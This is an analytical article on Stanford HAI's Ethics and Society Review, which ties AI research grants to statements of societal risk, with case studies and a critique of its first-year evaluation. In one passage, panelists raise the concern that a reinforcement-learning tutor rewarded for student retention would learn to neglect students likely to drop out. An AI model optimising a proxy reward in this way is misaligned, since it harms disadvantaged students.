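# Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: Reflection on Societal Harm as a Condition of AI Research Funding

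## Risks to society, and why Stanford tied their review to grant money

The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) at Stanford University requires applicants for certain research grants to state how their project could harm society and what they will do about it. A faculty panel comments on the statement, and the funder releases the money only after the applicants complete the process. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, adopted the requirement in a pilot that began in spring 2020. Four professors founded and co-chair the ESR: Michael Bernstein (computer science), Margaret Levi (political science), David Magnus (biomedical ethics) and Debra Satz (philosophy). According to the project's page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, it began as part of the university's Ethics, Society, and Technology Hub, and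 the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences administered it. By November 2024, when the team and Stanford HAI (2024) wrote to the National Science Foundation (NSF) about research ethics, it was based at Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society.

The idea came out of a rejected grant. Bernstein recalls, in Stanford University's *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*, that Satz remarked in an email about the rejection that existing review looked at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. He turned the remark into a proposal and found that Levi had been pursuing something similar in the social sciences. They pitched it to HAI, whose leaders put them in touch with Magnus. Betsy Rajala and Quinn Waeiss did much of the work of running and evaluating the process. The six of them described the process first in a June preprint,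 *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021), and then in a *PNAS* article that December, *Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021). The case for the ESR therefore comes largely from its founders and should be read with that in mind.

### Two kinds of risk

In the United States, a committee called an Institutional Review Board (IRB) reviews research for risks to the people who take part in it. This system was a response to abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles (respect for persons, beneficence and justice), which a federal regulation, the Common Rule, turned into requirements.

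Risks to human subjects affect the individuals whom researchers directly engage or study. Risks to human society arise as the work spreads, for example when a company adopts the technology, a government bases a policy on the finding, or someone else copies the method. The ESR asks applicants about societal risks to the society that the research targets, to groups within that society who may bear more than their share of the harm, and to the rest of the world.

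Under the Common Rule, an IRB weighing a study's risks should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy (US Department of Health and Human Services, *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text*, 2018).

Two projects show the limits of what an IRB reviews. One team of applicants used its ESR statement to discuss how to stop an assistive robot from hurting people during laboratory trials. An IRB would handle that risk, because the person at risk is a participant, the researchers' own procedure would cause the injury, and a safer protocol would prevent it. Another team, from medicine and electrical engineering, proposed a noninvasive sensor that detects stress at work, and its members worried about oppressive employers and repressive governments. A worker whose boss buys the finished product years later never joined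 a study or signed a consent form. An IRB can ask how the team will store its volunteers' readings, but under the sentence above it should not ask who will buy the sensor.

A single project can pose risks both to its participants and to society. Magnus describes a team developing wearable robots, which had thought carefully about every danger to its participants. The team had not considered the privacy problems that arise only when people wear such devices outside the laboratory, and even a flawless IRB application would not have revealed them.

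### Harm without human subjects

The founders argued that AI research can harm society even when it involves no human subjects, and that IRBs do not deal with that harm. They also argued that voluntary tools reach only researchers who choose to use them, and that statements written at publication come after the research design is fixed. They tied review to grants so that the university could step in early, while it could still withhold funding.

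The first step of the founders' argument is well supported. Much AI research is about algorithms, and Bernstein and colleagues report that Stanford's IRB does not regard such work as human-subjects research. Even research on personal information often escapes full review, because the Common Rule exempts secondary use of information that is publicly available or that the investigator records in a form that does not readily identify anyone. Yet even an unbiased face-recognition system could help an authoritarian state track down dissidents.

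One Stanford team, an earth scientist and a computer scientist, proposed AI models that interpret remote-sensing data for sustainability work. The team acknowledged that intelligence agencies in authoritarian states could use the models for mass surveillance, but argued that the added risk was minor because those states already had the resources to collect the data they needed. The ESR's panelists answered that naming a misuse does nothing by itself to prevent it, and that the team was assuming malicious actors would find other datasets more attractive. They suggested gathering data on how people in each region are surveyed now. They did not insist on a reply, and the project went ahead.

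I think the applicants' argument is a fair one about their own project and a poor one as a general excuse.

Almost any team could make it, and many small contributions can add up to a capability that none of the contributors would have wanted to build alone. It also doesn't address the other risk the applicants named, that their models might work worse in some parts of the world. To address that risk, they promised to benchmark the models globally, with particular attention to Africa.

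A broader objection is that AI may not deserve special treatment, since people have always been able to misuse research findings and scientists have mostly tolerated it. Elisa Hurley, the executive director of PRIMR, an association for research-ethics professionals, raised this objection against her own position and gave two answers. Models that learn from past data tend to reproduce past inequities, and because many models are opaque, the fault is hard to find and correct. These answers address bias and error, but they do not explain why a funder should worry more about deliberate misuse of AI than of chemistry. The founders' argument does not really depend on AI being special, since they make it about urban planning and research on elections too.

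### What IRBs leave out

According to the ESR's page, the Common Rule disallows review of consequences to human society. The regulation's wording is narrower. It covers only the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from research, and some harms to people outside a study are neither long-range nor caused by applying its findings. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, found no language that prohibits IRBs from considering people outside a study, such as a relative who catches an infection from a participant. It recommended that IRBs consider these people when the risk to them is more than minimal.

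The committee declined to widen the IRB's remit far enough to make a new panel unnecessary. It proposed a test of "causal proximity", meaning how directly a harm follows from the research. Its example is a study of aggression in the younger brothers of teenagers with criminal records. The results could stigmatize the teenagers' families, and an IRB should consider that harm. The results could also lead to policies that put those families under closer surveillance, but the committee excluded that harm as speculative and contingent. The stress sensor's effect on workers would also fall outside an IRB's review under this test, because a manufacturer would first have to make and sell the sensor and an employer would have to decide to use it.

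A reader who commented on Hurley's post suggested a way around the restriction. An IRB must weigh a study's risks against, among other things, the importance of the knowledge it will produce. The reader argued that if the foreseeable result is that people lose benefits or go to prison, that importance is negative and the board may count it. This might work for a study already before an IRB, but it would not cover the remote-sensing project, which had no human subjects and so did not need IRB review. Deleting the sentence on long-range effects, an option Hurley raises, would not cover that project either unless reformers also changed the definition of a human subject. The reader also saw a political danger, having heard a discussion that suggested some IRB staff would regard research in support of gun control as harmful.

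Microsoft Research's ethics review program, started in 2013, considers effects on communities and societies as well as individuals, and the ESR's founders drew on it in their design. They chose to work outside the IRB system partly because they wanted to be free to change their process as they learned, and partly because they feared that a heavy regulatory framework produces "ethical window dressing". But this meant that no federal regulation obliged anyone to take part, so the ESR needed another way to compel participation.

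### Volunteers and finished papers

Checklists, drop-in sessions and product reviews all existed by 2020. Bernstein and colleagues call them valuable but object that they are voluntary, so the people who use them are likely to be those who already care. A funding condition applies to every applicant, though some self-selection remains because researchers still decide where to apply. A few told the founders that they had applied to HAI's program because of the ESR.

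Conferences can also require researchers to consider societal impact when they submit papers. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impacts of their work, good and bad. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) compared this rule with IRBs and funders' requirements and noted that it takes effect later, because authors submit a paper after they have done the research. Still, of 13 papers that went to the conference's ethics advisers, the organizers rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. Researchers who expect to face the requirement again may also plan their next project differently. The founders' point about timing therefore applies more to the project under review than to a researcher's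 later work.

Prunkl and colleagues also list dangers that come with any compulsory statement, whenever it is written. Researchers may resent it or treat ethics as a box to tick. The British research funder UKRI dropped a separate impact section from its applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the proposal. An ESR statement is also a separate document, so it is open to the same criticism. The founders respond by requiring applicants to say how their research design reflects each principle they profess. They added this requirement after early applicants named risks and then mostly explained why those risks were unlikely.

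### The grant as a lever

In Stanford HAI's *A New Approach To Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact* (2021), Bernstein calls the application for internal funding the "one point of leverage." Most AI research at Stanford goes ahead without IRB review, but researchers often seek funding. The timing matters as much as the money, because a team can still change its data, models, collaborators and evaluation methods at the proposal stage. James Landay, then HAI's associate director, wanted the ethical questions to come up before ideas had turned into papers and products.

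The European Union's Horizon 2020 program had already put an ethics review at this point. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants filled in an ethics checklist and reviewers examined the proposals in line for funding, usually after the scientific evaluation. The ESR follows much the same order.

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a large British public funder, had already tried linking grants to a review of risks, with discouraging results. In a call on nanoscience for capturing and using carbon, which the University of Exeter dates to 2009, applicants had to submit a register of the risks their research posed to health, the environment and society. According to EPSRC (2010), peer reviewers assessed the register and the funding panel treated it as a secondary criterion. Owen and Goldberg (2010), in *Responsible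 Innovation*, found that applicants filled it in conservatively. Most of the risks they listed concerned the health of the researchers handling the nanoparticles. They identified few wider environmental impacts and no future impacts on society.

The British applicants had an early prompt and a financial reason to take it seriously, but they still wrote about laboratory safety, much as the Stanford robot team did a decade later. The prompt and the incentive got them to write something but didn't give them the knowledge to write about larger impacts. Prunkl and colleagues note that applicants said in interviews that they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth", while those who engaged with larger impacts had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This is the best argument for the ESR's panel, which is drawn from many departments and talks to applicants about what they missed.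 The British scheme had no such panel. The British experience also counts against the Stanford design in one respect, because delegates at a workshop on the pilot agreed that such work belonged at the level of a whole research program rather than a single project. A program-level review could at least add up risks that are small in each project, as the remote-sensing team reasonably said theirs were.

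Researchers can also avoid the review by getting their money elsewhere. The founders concede this and use it to defend the ESR against the charge that it threatens academic freedom, replying that anyone may pursue the same work with other funds. Avoiding review could become harder if more funders adopted similar requirements. The CHIPS and Science Act directs the NSF to bring ethical and social considerations into its merit review, as UIDP's *Contemporary Concerns* (2024) reports, and the ESR team urged the agency to ask applicants about possible harms alongside the benefits they already describe. Each funder that agrees would also weaken the founders' reply on academic freedom, because researchers would have fewer other sources of money.

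Grants also do not always come early in a project. One researcher told the founders' interviewers that the panel's comments on data collection could have changed the project, but the team had already collected its data.

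## How a proposal passes through the review

Stanford researchers applying for an HAI grant submit an ESR statement with their proposal. The statement is about a page long for a small grant and up to several pages for a large or complicated one. In it, applicants promise what the ESR calls mitigations, which are specific features of the research that should make a harm less likely or less severe.

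Before any panelist reads the statement, HAI reviews the proposals for scientific merit and forwards only those it would like to fund. This spares the panel a lot of reading. It also means that applicants HAI turns down at this stage have thought about societal harm without getting the panel's comments.

The sequence depends on HAI's administrative cooperation. As Bernstein and colleagues explain, the funder has to schedule time for a second review and estimate the number of proposals so that the ESR can form a panel of the right size. It also has to let the ESR contact applicants before they officially hear whether they won funding. Since the ESR sees only proposals that HAI likes, applicants who hear concerns from the panel can also take this as a fairly good sign that they will be funded.

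### Two readers and a private score

At least two panelists review each proposal, one from its broad field, such as medicine or engineering, and another with a complementary perspective. The panelist from the field can judge whether a safeguard would work, while someone from history or anthropology may notice a harm that engineers don't usually discuss.

Both panelists read the proposal and the statement, then give a score from 1 ("no concern") to 5 ("very concerned") and written comments. The comments address what the risks are, whether the applicants have found principles or strategies for dealing with them, and whether they have built those into the research design. To learn the job, panelists get past proposals with the ESR's responses and can join open video calls with one another.

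The chairs use the score to decide which proposals need discussion and where to set the cutoff for requiring a reply, but applicants never see it. Keeping it private probably stops the comments from looking like a grade, but it also withholds information applicants want. One engineer complained to the founders' interviewers that the feedback was a string of "have you thought of X?" questions, with no indication of how serious the panel considered each issue.

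The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores. The assigned panelists describe each project and their reactions, and the others add theirs. Panelists have disagreed about how hard to press applicants and about when weak methods count as an ethical problem. Sociologists tend to consider them one, because a wrong finding can mislead public policy. By the end of the meeting, the chairs and panelists decide which proposals to recommend immediately and which need a response from the applicants first. Panelists then have a short time to edit their comments before the applicants receive them.

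### Release or another round

All applicants receive both panelists' comments. Some also learn that the ESR will recommend their project, and they can continue the conversation if they like. The others must respond before the ESR recommends funding, a step called iteration. In the first year, the teams that had to respond included every team with a large grant but only a minority of those with seed grants. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the iteration takes one to two weeks, and applicants submit their replies, including any new commitments, as addenda to the original statement.

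The first round of comments is anonymous because the founders wanted to protect relationships between panelists and applicants, who work at the same university. A professor who tells a colleague that her project could help a police state may later need that colleague's vote on a hiring committee. The protection is imperfect because the ESR publishes its list of panelists. The seven faculty members on the 2021–2022 panel came from seven different fields, so a comment that draws on the history of science would not be hard to trace.

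After the first round, the chairs become the applicants' point of contact. They pass each reply to the relevant panelists for their opinions, then write back with the ESR's view and their own assessment. This lets the conversation continue without revealing the panelists' identities, and it puts the most experienced people on the most difficult projects. The two sides continue by email if they are nearing agreement, and otherwise they can meet.

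A researcher can satisfy the panel without conceding anything. Panelists asked one earth scientist how the team would share its findings on sea level with nearby Indigenous communities. The researcher answered that people in the field did not usually do this, because living close to an ice sheet does not expose a community to more sea-level change than others. The panelists accepted the explanation and dropped the question. The researcher told the interviewers that a bureaucratic process would have required "some sort of answer".

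The review ends with a recommendation from the ESR to HAI. Stanford HAI told the NSF in 2024 that if the available mitigations are too weak for the risk, the ESR explains to the team why it thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks and then informs the funder. The founders call a recommendation against funding a last resort. HAI always makes the final decision, and its executive leadership decides if the applicants and the panel cannot agree. Applicants must complete the review to get their money, but HAI could fund a project against the panel's advice.

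### The tutoring grant

Bernstein and colleagues published three cases that best show what the panel accepts as a mitigation. The most thorough exchange concerned a large grant for AI tutoring systems, which six faculty members from computer science, education and psychology planned to test online and in ordinary schools. The panel asked them about teachers' jobs, the data, and what the systems would learn to do.

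On jobs, the applicants had written that they design tools to "force-multiply teachers" and would offer fully autonomous teaching only where no human was available. The panelists asked what specifically in the system would make it more useful for helping teachers than for replacing them. The team pointed to research that ranks teachers among the workers AI is least likely to displace. It also committed to designing the systems on the assumption that a teacher is in the room with the student.

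The constraint matters much more than the citation, because a school that buys software built around a teacher's presence will find it harder to do without the teacher. The ESR team later gave the NSF a similar example, of a tool that helps doctors make decisions. They wrote that a promise of "augmenting, not replacing" the doctor might not satisfy panelists alone, and that panelists might ask how the design puts it into effect. A student who uses the tutoring system online may still have no teacher in the room, and Bernstein and colleagues do not say how the tutoring team planned to handle that.

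The panelists worried that the tutor would work best for communities that already had the means to benefit from it. They asked whether the data would reflect students of different backgrounds and how the team would recruit them. The team assigned this work to a member who specializes in inclusive education for marginalized communities, and promised to test whether the system's performance carried over to diverse groups. The test is the stronger commitment because it could reveal a problem that the team would then have to address.

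The panel's last question was about the model's objective. Suppose developers train a tutor by reinforcement learning, in which a system adjusts its behavior to increase a numerical reward, and the reward depends on how many students stay with the program. Extra help might raise one student's chance of staying from 60 to 90 percent and another's from 10 to 20 percent. If the tutor can help only one of them, it increases its expected reward more by helping the first, and over many such choices it will learn to neglect the students most likely to drop out. Those students are disproportionately from poor families, so the tutor would disadvantage poor students even if it had no information about income.

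The team replied that finding a way around this was one of the goals of the research, and it committed to working with experts in educational equity throughout. This commitment is the team's weakest because it specifies neither a different reward nor a result that would count as failure. But it is hard to see what else the team could honestly have promised about a problem it had not yet solved, and the tests on diverse groups might at least reveal the neglect. The panelists were satisfied on every point and passed the proposal.

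### Two easier passes

The panel did not require the remote-sensing team to reply. The team had played down the added risk of surveillance and promised to focus its models solely on sustainability, but that promise does not bind an intelligence agency that uses the published model. The panelists also praised the idea of pairing the model with a forensic one but did not pursue it.

It is not obvious why the tutoring team had to answer and this one did not. The tutoring grant was much larger, and the panel may have been less worried about remote sensing. Either way, the ESR's recommendation meant only that the panel was content to give advice and leave the team to act on it, not that the team had a working safeguard against the misuse it had named.

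The stress-sensing team had to respond to the panel. Employers and governments might misuse its sensor, but the team's statement said only that it would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panelists asked which design features would address this danger. One panelist also pointed the team to earlier work on giving participants their own stress readings, a good idea that concerns the people in the study more than society.

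The researchers met the chair responsible for their proposal and then wrote a reply about how they would protect data. They still did not address what happens once a company sells the sensor. When the ESR pressed them on this, they committed to explaining the privacy-preserving parts of their design and why they matter in every paper from the project. The ESR judged this commitment and the conversations "appropriate to the level of risk" and recommended the grant.

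The promise does little to protect workers directly. An employer who wants to monitor staff has no reason to prefer a sensor that withholds their readings, and a manufacturer has every reason to build what employers will buy. A passage on privacy in a scientific paper changes neither incentive. It could help indirectly, because a company that wants to respect privacy could copy a published design that works, and a union or legislator could cite that design when a manufacturer claims that the technology requires surveillance.

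How much that is worth depends on the design. If the sensor does its calculations on the wearer's device and never sends the readings anywhere, an employer cannot collect them unless someone rebuilds the sensor. If the readings go to an encrypted database, they are protected from thieves, but an employer who holds the key can still read them. Bernstein and colleagues do not say which approach the team chose, and they offer no evidence that its papers influenced anyone. By their account, the ESR persuaded the researchers to speak publicly about the harm but not to do anything that would make it much less likely.

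### How the form changed

Applicants for the first seed grants to go through the process filled in a form that used the review's older name, the Ethics Review Board. Stanford HAI's *HAI Seed Grants 2020* divided the statement into two parts. Applicants first described the risks, then set out general principles that researchers in their field should follow and translated those into decisions about their own design. They were to imagine someone else building on the work. This layout made it easy to list several risks in the first part and address only some of them in the second.

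Stanford's Ethics and Society Review revised its instructions, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, after working with more than 70 proposals. The revised instructions recommend that applicants treat each risk separately and write a description of the risk, a principle that researchers in the field should follow, and a commitment that puts the principle into practice. For example, a team developing an algorithm that senses wellbeing might collect too little data from people on low incomes. The principle would be that training data and evaluation should include the communities the algorithm will affect, and the commitment would be to recruit people on low incomes for both. With this layout, a panelist can see at once if a risk has no commitment.

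The instructions also list four common kinds of risk, with an example of each:

- **Representativeness:** the data, the participants or the intended users leave some groups out.
- **Diverse design and deployment:** the people whom the work affects have no say in it.
- **Dual use:** someone turns the technology to a harmful purpose.
- **Harms to subgroups:** the research succeeds, and a particular group suffers for it.

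Some of the examples closely resemble the published cases. Under harms to subgroups, the ESR mentions teachers who lose their jobs to better educational software, and it suggests an algorithm that requires a teacher's input and oversight. Under dual use, it suggests that researchers use Stanford's "bully pulpit" to promote privacy, much as the stress-sensing team promised, but it first lists a firmer commitment to run the algorithm on the user's device and keep all data local. An applicant who makes both commitments will do more for workers than one who only makes a promise about papers.

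Applicants had asked for this kind of help, although the founders noticed that many had not spent time on the existing materials. One social scientist, who also wanted more guidance, warned that statements could become "template-y". By 2024 the team had reworked the template again. Applicants now had to state the type of risk, who could suffer from it, and what they would do about it. The template included questions to prompt them, such as whose interests the project excludes and what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions.

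The examples seem to have helped at least one team, which wanted to predict the toxicity of new chemicals. They led the team to realize that someone could use its tool to design poisons. The researchers promised to publicize the tool's intended uses and to monitor how people used it. The panelists urged them to go further, because the tool would attract malicious users. The team consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the ESR. The ESR then began developing a framework for dealing with the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The panel evidently expects more where the potential harm is worse, since a promise of publicity alone had been close to enough for the stress sensor.

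In all these versions, applicants have had to propose mitigations, and an argument that a harm is unlikely does not count as one. The founders set this rule because they want researchers to reduce harm, and arguing that a harm is unlikely does not change the project. The rule also makes sense because applicants have money at stake when they estimate the odds, and nobody on the panel can check a forecast about how strangers will use a technology in ten years. Probability still matters to the outcome, since a panel needs some idea of how likely a harm is to decide what is appropriate to the level of risk. The remote-sensing team argued that harm was unlikely, and its project passed although the panelists were not persuaded.

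### The requirement in 2026

In late November 2026, Stanford HAI still required all proposals to undergo an Ethics and Society Review (ESR) before it released funds, according to its *Grants* page. The institute was then taking applications for grants in AI and health, due on January 19, 2027. Projects selected in the 2024 round of that program went through the ESR, according to Stanford University's *2024 RAISE Health Seed Grants*.

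The most detailed example is Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants*, which offered about 25 grants of up to $75,000 each, with applications due on August 18. Applicants had to devote the third page of the proposal to an ESR statement, and HAI warned them that the panel might ask for more detail. HAI also listed the ESR's recommendation among its selection criteria, alongside novelty and intellectual merit. Originally, the panel saw only projects that HAI had already decided it wanted to fund. If HAI now uses the recommendation to choose between competing proposals, a team could miss out on a grant because of a lukewarm recommendation, even if no one formally advised against the project.

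The rule is less clear for other programs. Stanford HAI and the Hoover Institution's *Call for HAI-Hoover TPA Seed Grants on AI and Geopolitics*, with a deadline of May 1, 2026, required an ethics statement of only one to three paragraphs and did not mention the ESR. The organizers said they would review proposals for merit and fit with the call, yet they invited projects on monitoring terrorist threats and illicit nuclear activities, which would probably raise questions about surveillance from a panel. HAI's list includes a policy grant with the same deadline and nearly the same description, so the general rule ought to cover it. Either the ESR panel reviews these projects using a much shorter statement, or HAI makes exceptions.

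HAI's largest grants, the Hoffman-Yee grants, pay up to $500,000 in the first year and up to $2 million more after that. In the first round of Stanford HAI's *2026 Hoffman-Yee Grant*, applicants sent a two-page letter answering questions that included "What are the risks and payoffs?" HAI did not mention the ESR at that stage. That fits the usual order, in which the ESR panel reviews proposals after merit review, but the evidence that these projects still go through the ESR is HAI's general statement about all its grants.

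## What the first-year study and later counts show

Most of the evidence about the ESR's effects comes from its first year, when Bernstein and colleagues surveyed and interviewed applicants and analyzed what applicants and panelists had written. The evidence is strongest that researchers accept the ESR, weaker that they learn of risks they had missed, and weaker still that they change their projects. Nobody has measured whether the ESR reduces harm to society.

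In that first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for seed grants. All six large-grant teams and ten of the seed-grant teams had to answer the panel's comments, and three of those ten had to do so more than once. The ESR eventually supported every project.

The founders surveyed only the lead researchers on the seed grants, and people from 23 of the 35 projects replied. Between December 2020 and February 2021, interviewers who were not ESR or HAI faculty spoke with 16 people from 15 of the projects, five of which had gone through iteration. Because the study covered only seed grants, its results leave out the tutoring team and the other large projects, which stood to receive the most money.

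In *PNAS*, Bernstein and colleagues kept the preprint's headline percentages and added confidence intervals. The intervals fit 26 respondents rather than 23, so some projects probably sent more than one reply. The study's best-known figure, 58%, matches 15 out of 26, but no whole number out of 23 gives that percentage. With so few respondents, one person's answer changes a survey percentage by about four points. The number of interviewed projects is also slightly uncertain, because Bernstein and colleagues' slides for a later talk give it as 13 but list fields that still add up to 15.

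### Do researchers accept it?

Every respondent was willing to submit to the ESR again. The options were unwilling, willing if required, and willing voluntarily. Among those who had passed without iteration, 37% would do so only if required. That answer is weak evidence of support, since a researcher who considers the review useless but wants the grant could also give it. In the preprint's introduction, the founders write that all the respondents "wished to keep the ESR process in place", which is a stronger claim than the answers support.

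Every respondent who had iterated said they would do it again voluntarily, although they had done more work. Perhaps they valued the exchange itself. Three of the interviewees who iterated said that revising their statement was the most helpful part. But only ten seed teams had to iterate, and some of them may not have replied.

The respondents also had reason to be pleased, because HAI had picked their projects and the ESR had backed all of them. The founders did not survey the applicants whom HAI turned down. The interviewers promised confidentiality but told participants that a report would go to HAI's executive committee. Knowing this may have made people who hoped for another grant more polite.

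Even if the leaders of all 12 projects that did not respond would have refused to go through the ESR again, about two-thirds of the projects would still have been willing. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, Bernstein says he had expected researchers to complain about red tape. The statement's short length probably helped. No interviewee wanted it shorter than a page, but nearly all said they would not have had time for a more burdensome process, so they may not welcome one.

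The Stanford Daily, the university's student newspaper, reported in June 2023 that the ESR was also receiving ad hoc requests to review proposed projects, but did not say how many. Requests made when no grant depends on them are better evidence that researchers value the review than survey answers are.

### Do they learn of new risks?

In 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panelists identified at least one risk that the applicants had not mentioned. These included 18 of the 25 projects that passed without a reply, so panelists raised new risks even on projects that worried them less.

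To see what applicants and panelists each tended to notice, one author sorted the risks in all the statements and comments into 14 themes. For the panelists, Bernstein and colleagues counted only risks that the applicants had not explicitly identified. The table gives the number of proposals, out of 35, for each of the eight most frequent themes.

| Theme | Raised by applicants | Added by panelists |
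|---|---|---|
| Representativeness | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB | 14 | 6 |
| Diverse design and deployment | 13 | 8 |
| Dual use | 10 | 8 |
| Harms to society | 10 | 5 |
| Harms to subgroups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 1 |
| Tool or user error | 2 | 4 |

Applicants most often considered who was missing from their data, their participants or their intended users. Panelists most often added harms to particular groups. The difference makes sense, because people who build models already know how to look for gaps in a dataset and can fix them by collecting more data. Seeing that a working tool will be out of reach for poorer people requires knowing how those people live. This is some support for bringing in readers from other fields.

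Researchers and panelists put a good deal of effort into issues the ESR was not meant to cover. Fourteen of the 35 statements discussed IRB issues, such as consent and data security, and panelists added such issues on six proposals. These issues tied with representativeness as the panelists' fourth most common theme, but the founders left them out of the abstract's list of the panel's most common concerns. One engineer who had been through iteration could not see how the ESR differed from an IRB.

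A second author coded a sample of the same material to check the sorting. The two authors' agreement averaged 0.96 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so they applied the themes consistently. This check did not test whether a different pair of panelists would have raised the same risks. The founders think the overall level of concern would be similar, but they had not tested agreement on specific kinds of risk.

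Applicants may also have known about a risk but had no room for it in a one-page statement. The engineer who complained about a string of "have you thought of X?" questions added that the team had already thought of most of them. The interviews give a better idea of what was new. Eight people said the process raised issues they had not considered, and six more said it made them think harder about issues they already had in mind.

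Some of this happened before any panelist had commented. One engineer said their team spent two hours coming up with "bad ways of using this technology" because it did not want to embarrass itself in front of the panel. A psychologist had been unaware of some of the ethical implications of the project's AI work until the statement prompted a conversation with a co-investigator. A funder might get these benefits from a written statement alone, although the engineer's team worked harder because it expected someone to read the result.

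Ten interviewees said they engaged with research ethics frequently or increasingly, but when interviewers asked what they had in mind, only three mentioned anything beyond an IRB's concerns.

Panelists identified risks far more often than they suggested ways to address them. They raised new risks on 26 proposals but suggested specific mitigations on only six, pointed to earlier work on four and named a possible collaborator on two. A medical researcher told the interviewers that the ESR had not helped with the hard part, deciding whether a project's benefits outweighed its risks. The founders admit that panelists tend to act like reviewers when they are supposed to coach. Experienced academics are used to listing what is wrong with a proposal, and the founders' training materials had evidently not changed that habit.

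### Do they change their projects?

In the survey, 58% of respondents agreed that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. Among those who had gone through iteration, the figure was 67%, probably four of six people or six of nine.

Twelve of the 35 projects never replied, so the share of all projects that the ESR influenced could be far from 58%. Assuming one reply per project, 58% of the 23 that replied is about 13.3 projects. The share of all 35 would then be 38% (13.3/35) if the ESR influenced none of the 12 that didn't reply, and 72% (25.3/35) if it influenced all of them. The range widens further because the 23 projects actually had 26 respondents. The 15 people who reported an influence could have come from as few as 12 projects or as many as 15, which gives limits of 34% and 77%.

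The published confidence interval, 37 to 77%, is about as wide, but it accounts for the chance variation expected when respondents are a random sample, and these respondents chose whether to reply.

Both calculations depend on the answers being accurate. When interviewers asked for particulars, only four of the 16 interviewees could name a concrete change. One had changed how the team engaged with local experts, and another had changed the project's approach to privacy and dual use. An engineer working on buildings that respond to people's wellbeing said the team "might flip our whole research approach" to make privacy the leading question. Bernstein and colleagues describe this as a change in the guiding research question, though the engineer said only that it might happen. A team that starts from privacy is likely to collect different data, which is the sort of early change the founders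 hoped for.

Six more interviewees had barely begun their research and expected the ESR to shape it later. Adding them to the four gives ten out of 16, or 63%, which is close to the survey's 58%. I suspect that much of the influence reported in the survey was also an expectation that had not yet led to a decision about data or methods. The founders planned to ask grantees for updates in their annual reports, but have not published results showing how many of these expectations came true.

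Five of the remaining six saw no change, and the sixth had already collected the data that the panel asked about. No change may have been the right result for projects with little risk. That explanation is less convincing for the engineer who had to answer the panel repeatedly and found the last round "a little bit like busy work", because the questions were never going to affect the design.

The study also has no comparison group. Researchers often revise their plans between a proposal and the start of work even without an ethics review, so some of these changes might have happened anyway. The founders acknowledge that they don't know what participants thought about research ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied because of the ESR. It is hard to say which way this biases the result, because people who already care about ethics may be quicker to credit the review but may also have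 dealt with the obvious problems before the panel saw them.

Outside readers could have scored the versions of each project's plans written before and after the panel's comments, without knowing which was which, or compared HAI proposals from before 2020 with later ones. Either test would have shown whether the plans improved on paper, but not whether the researchers followed them.

Later accounts state the survey result more strongly than the study did. In the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences interview, Bernstein says that over half of researchers felt the process had "positively influenced" their design, and later that it benefited "half of projects". The published survey item covers influence but does not specify whether it was positive. The Stanford Daily applied the answers to all 16 grants that went through iteration, although six of those were large grants whose leaders never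 received the survey. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on dual use in language technology, presents the influence on proposals as something the founders tested and confirmed, but they found only that about 15 people, surveyed soon after HAI had chosen to fund them, believed it had occurred.

### Does society suffer less harm?

The founders came closest to this question when they asked about bad publicity. In the survey, 73% of respondents, including everyone who had gone through iteration, agreed that the ESR had made public criticism of their project less likely. This is a forecast by the people who would face the criticism. A project can also escape criticism because nobody notices the harm it does, or because its researchers have learned to describe their work more carefully.

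In September 2021, members of the Data Ethics Club, a discussion group of academics and people from industry, objected that the evaluation in the preprint by Bernstein and colleagues covered how participants felt, not whether the process achieved its aim. They also noted that people the research might affect had no part in the decisions. Both objections are fair. The founders call the absence of community stakeholders an obvious limitation, and Bernstein and colleagues list how to measure the ESR's impact as an open question in their later slides.

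Whether the ESR reduces harm to society would be difficult to measure. Suppose that one project in 20 would seriously harm society, and that the review halves the risk. Among 41 projects, we would expect about two harmful ones without the ESR and one with it, a difference that chance could easily produce. The harm might also take ten years to appear and have many other causes. It would be much more practical to study whether researchers kept their promises, such as whether the stress-sensing team's papers explain its privacy design, or whether the tutoring systems are still designed for use with a teacher in the room. This would not measure harm either, but it would show whether researchers carried out the mitigations, which they must do for the mitigations to reduce harm.

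### The record since the first year

No independent evaluation of the ESR appears to have followed the first-year study. Stanford University writes on its project page that the team is "always evaluating whether the ESR is helping", but the only results there are from that study.

By November 2024, the ESR had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals, worth more than $67 million in funding, according to a letter to the NSF from the ESR team and Stanford HAI (2024). The ESR's staff code every proposal and the panelists' comments on it. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and the worsening of existing inequities in 60%. Erosion of privacy came up in 45%, errors by the tool or model in 34%, exclusion of affected communities in 26% and user error in 23%.

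These figures can show a funder what such a panel will spend its time on. They are less useful for judging whether the panel helps, because the letter doesn't separate the risks that applicants named from those that panelists added.

Comparisons with the first year are also risky. Dual use appeared in ten of the 35 early statements and panelists added it on eight proposals, so it came up in at most 51% of projects, compared with 61% for misuse in the later count. Generative AI may well have made misuse a more pressing concern, but the ESR had also begun to list dual use among the common risks in its instructions, and applicants are likely to write about risks they see listed. The categories also seem to have changed. At least 37% of the early projects raised the inclusion of affected people and other perspectives in design, while the figure for the nearest category in 2024 is 26%.

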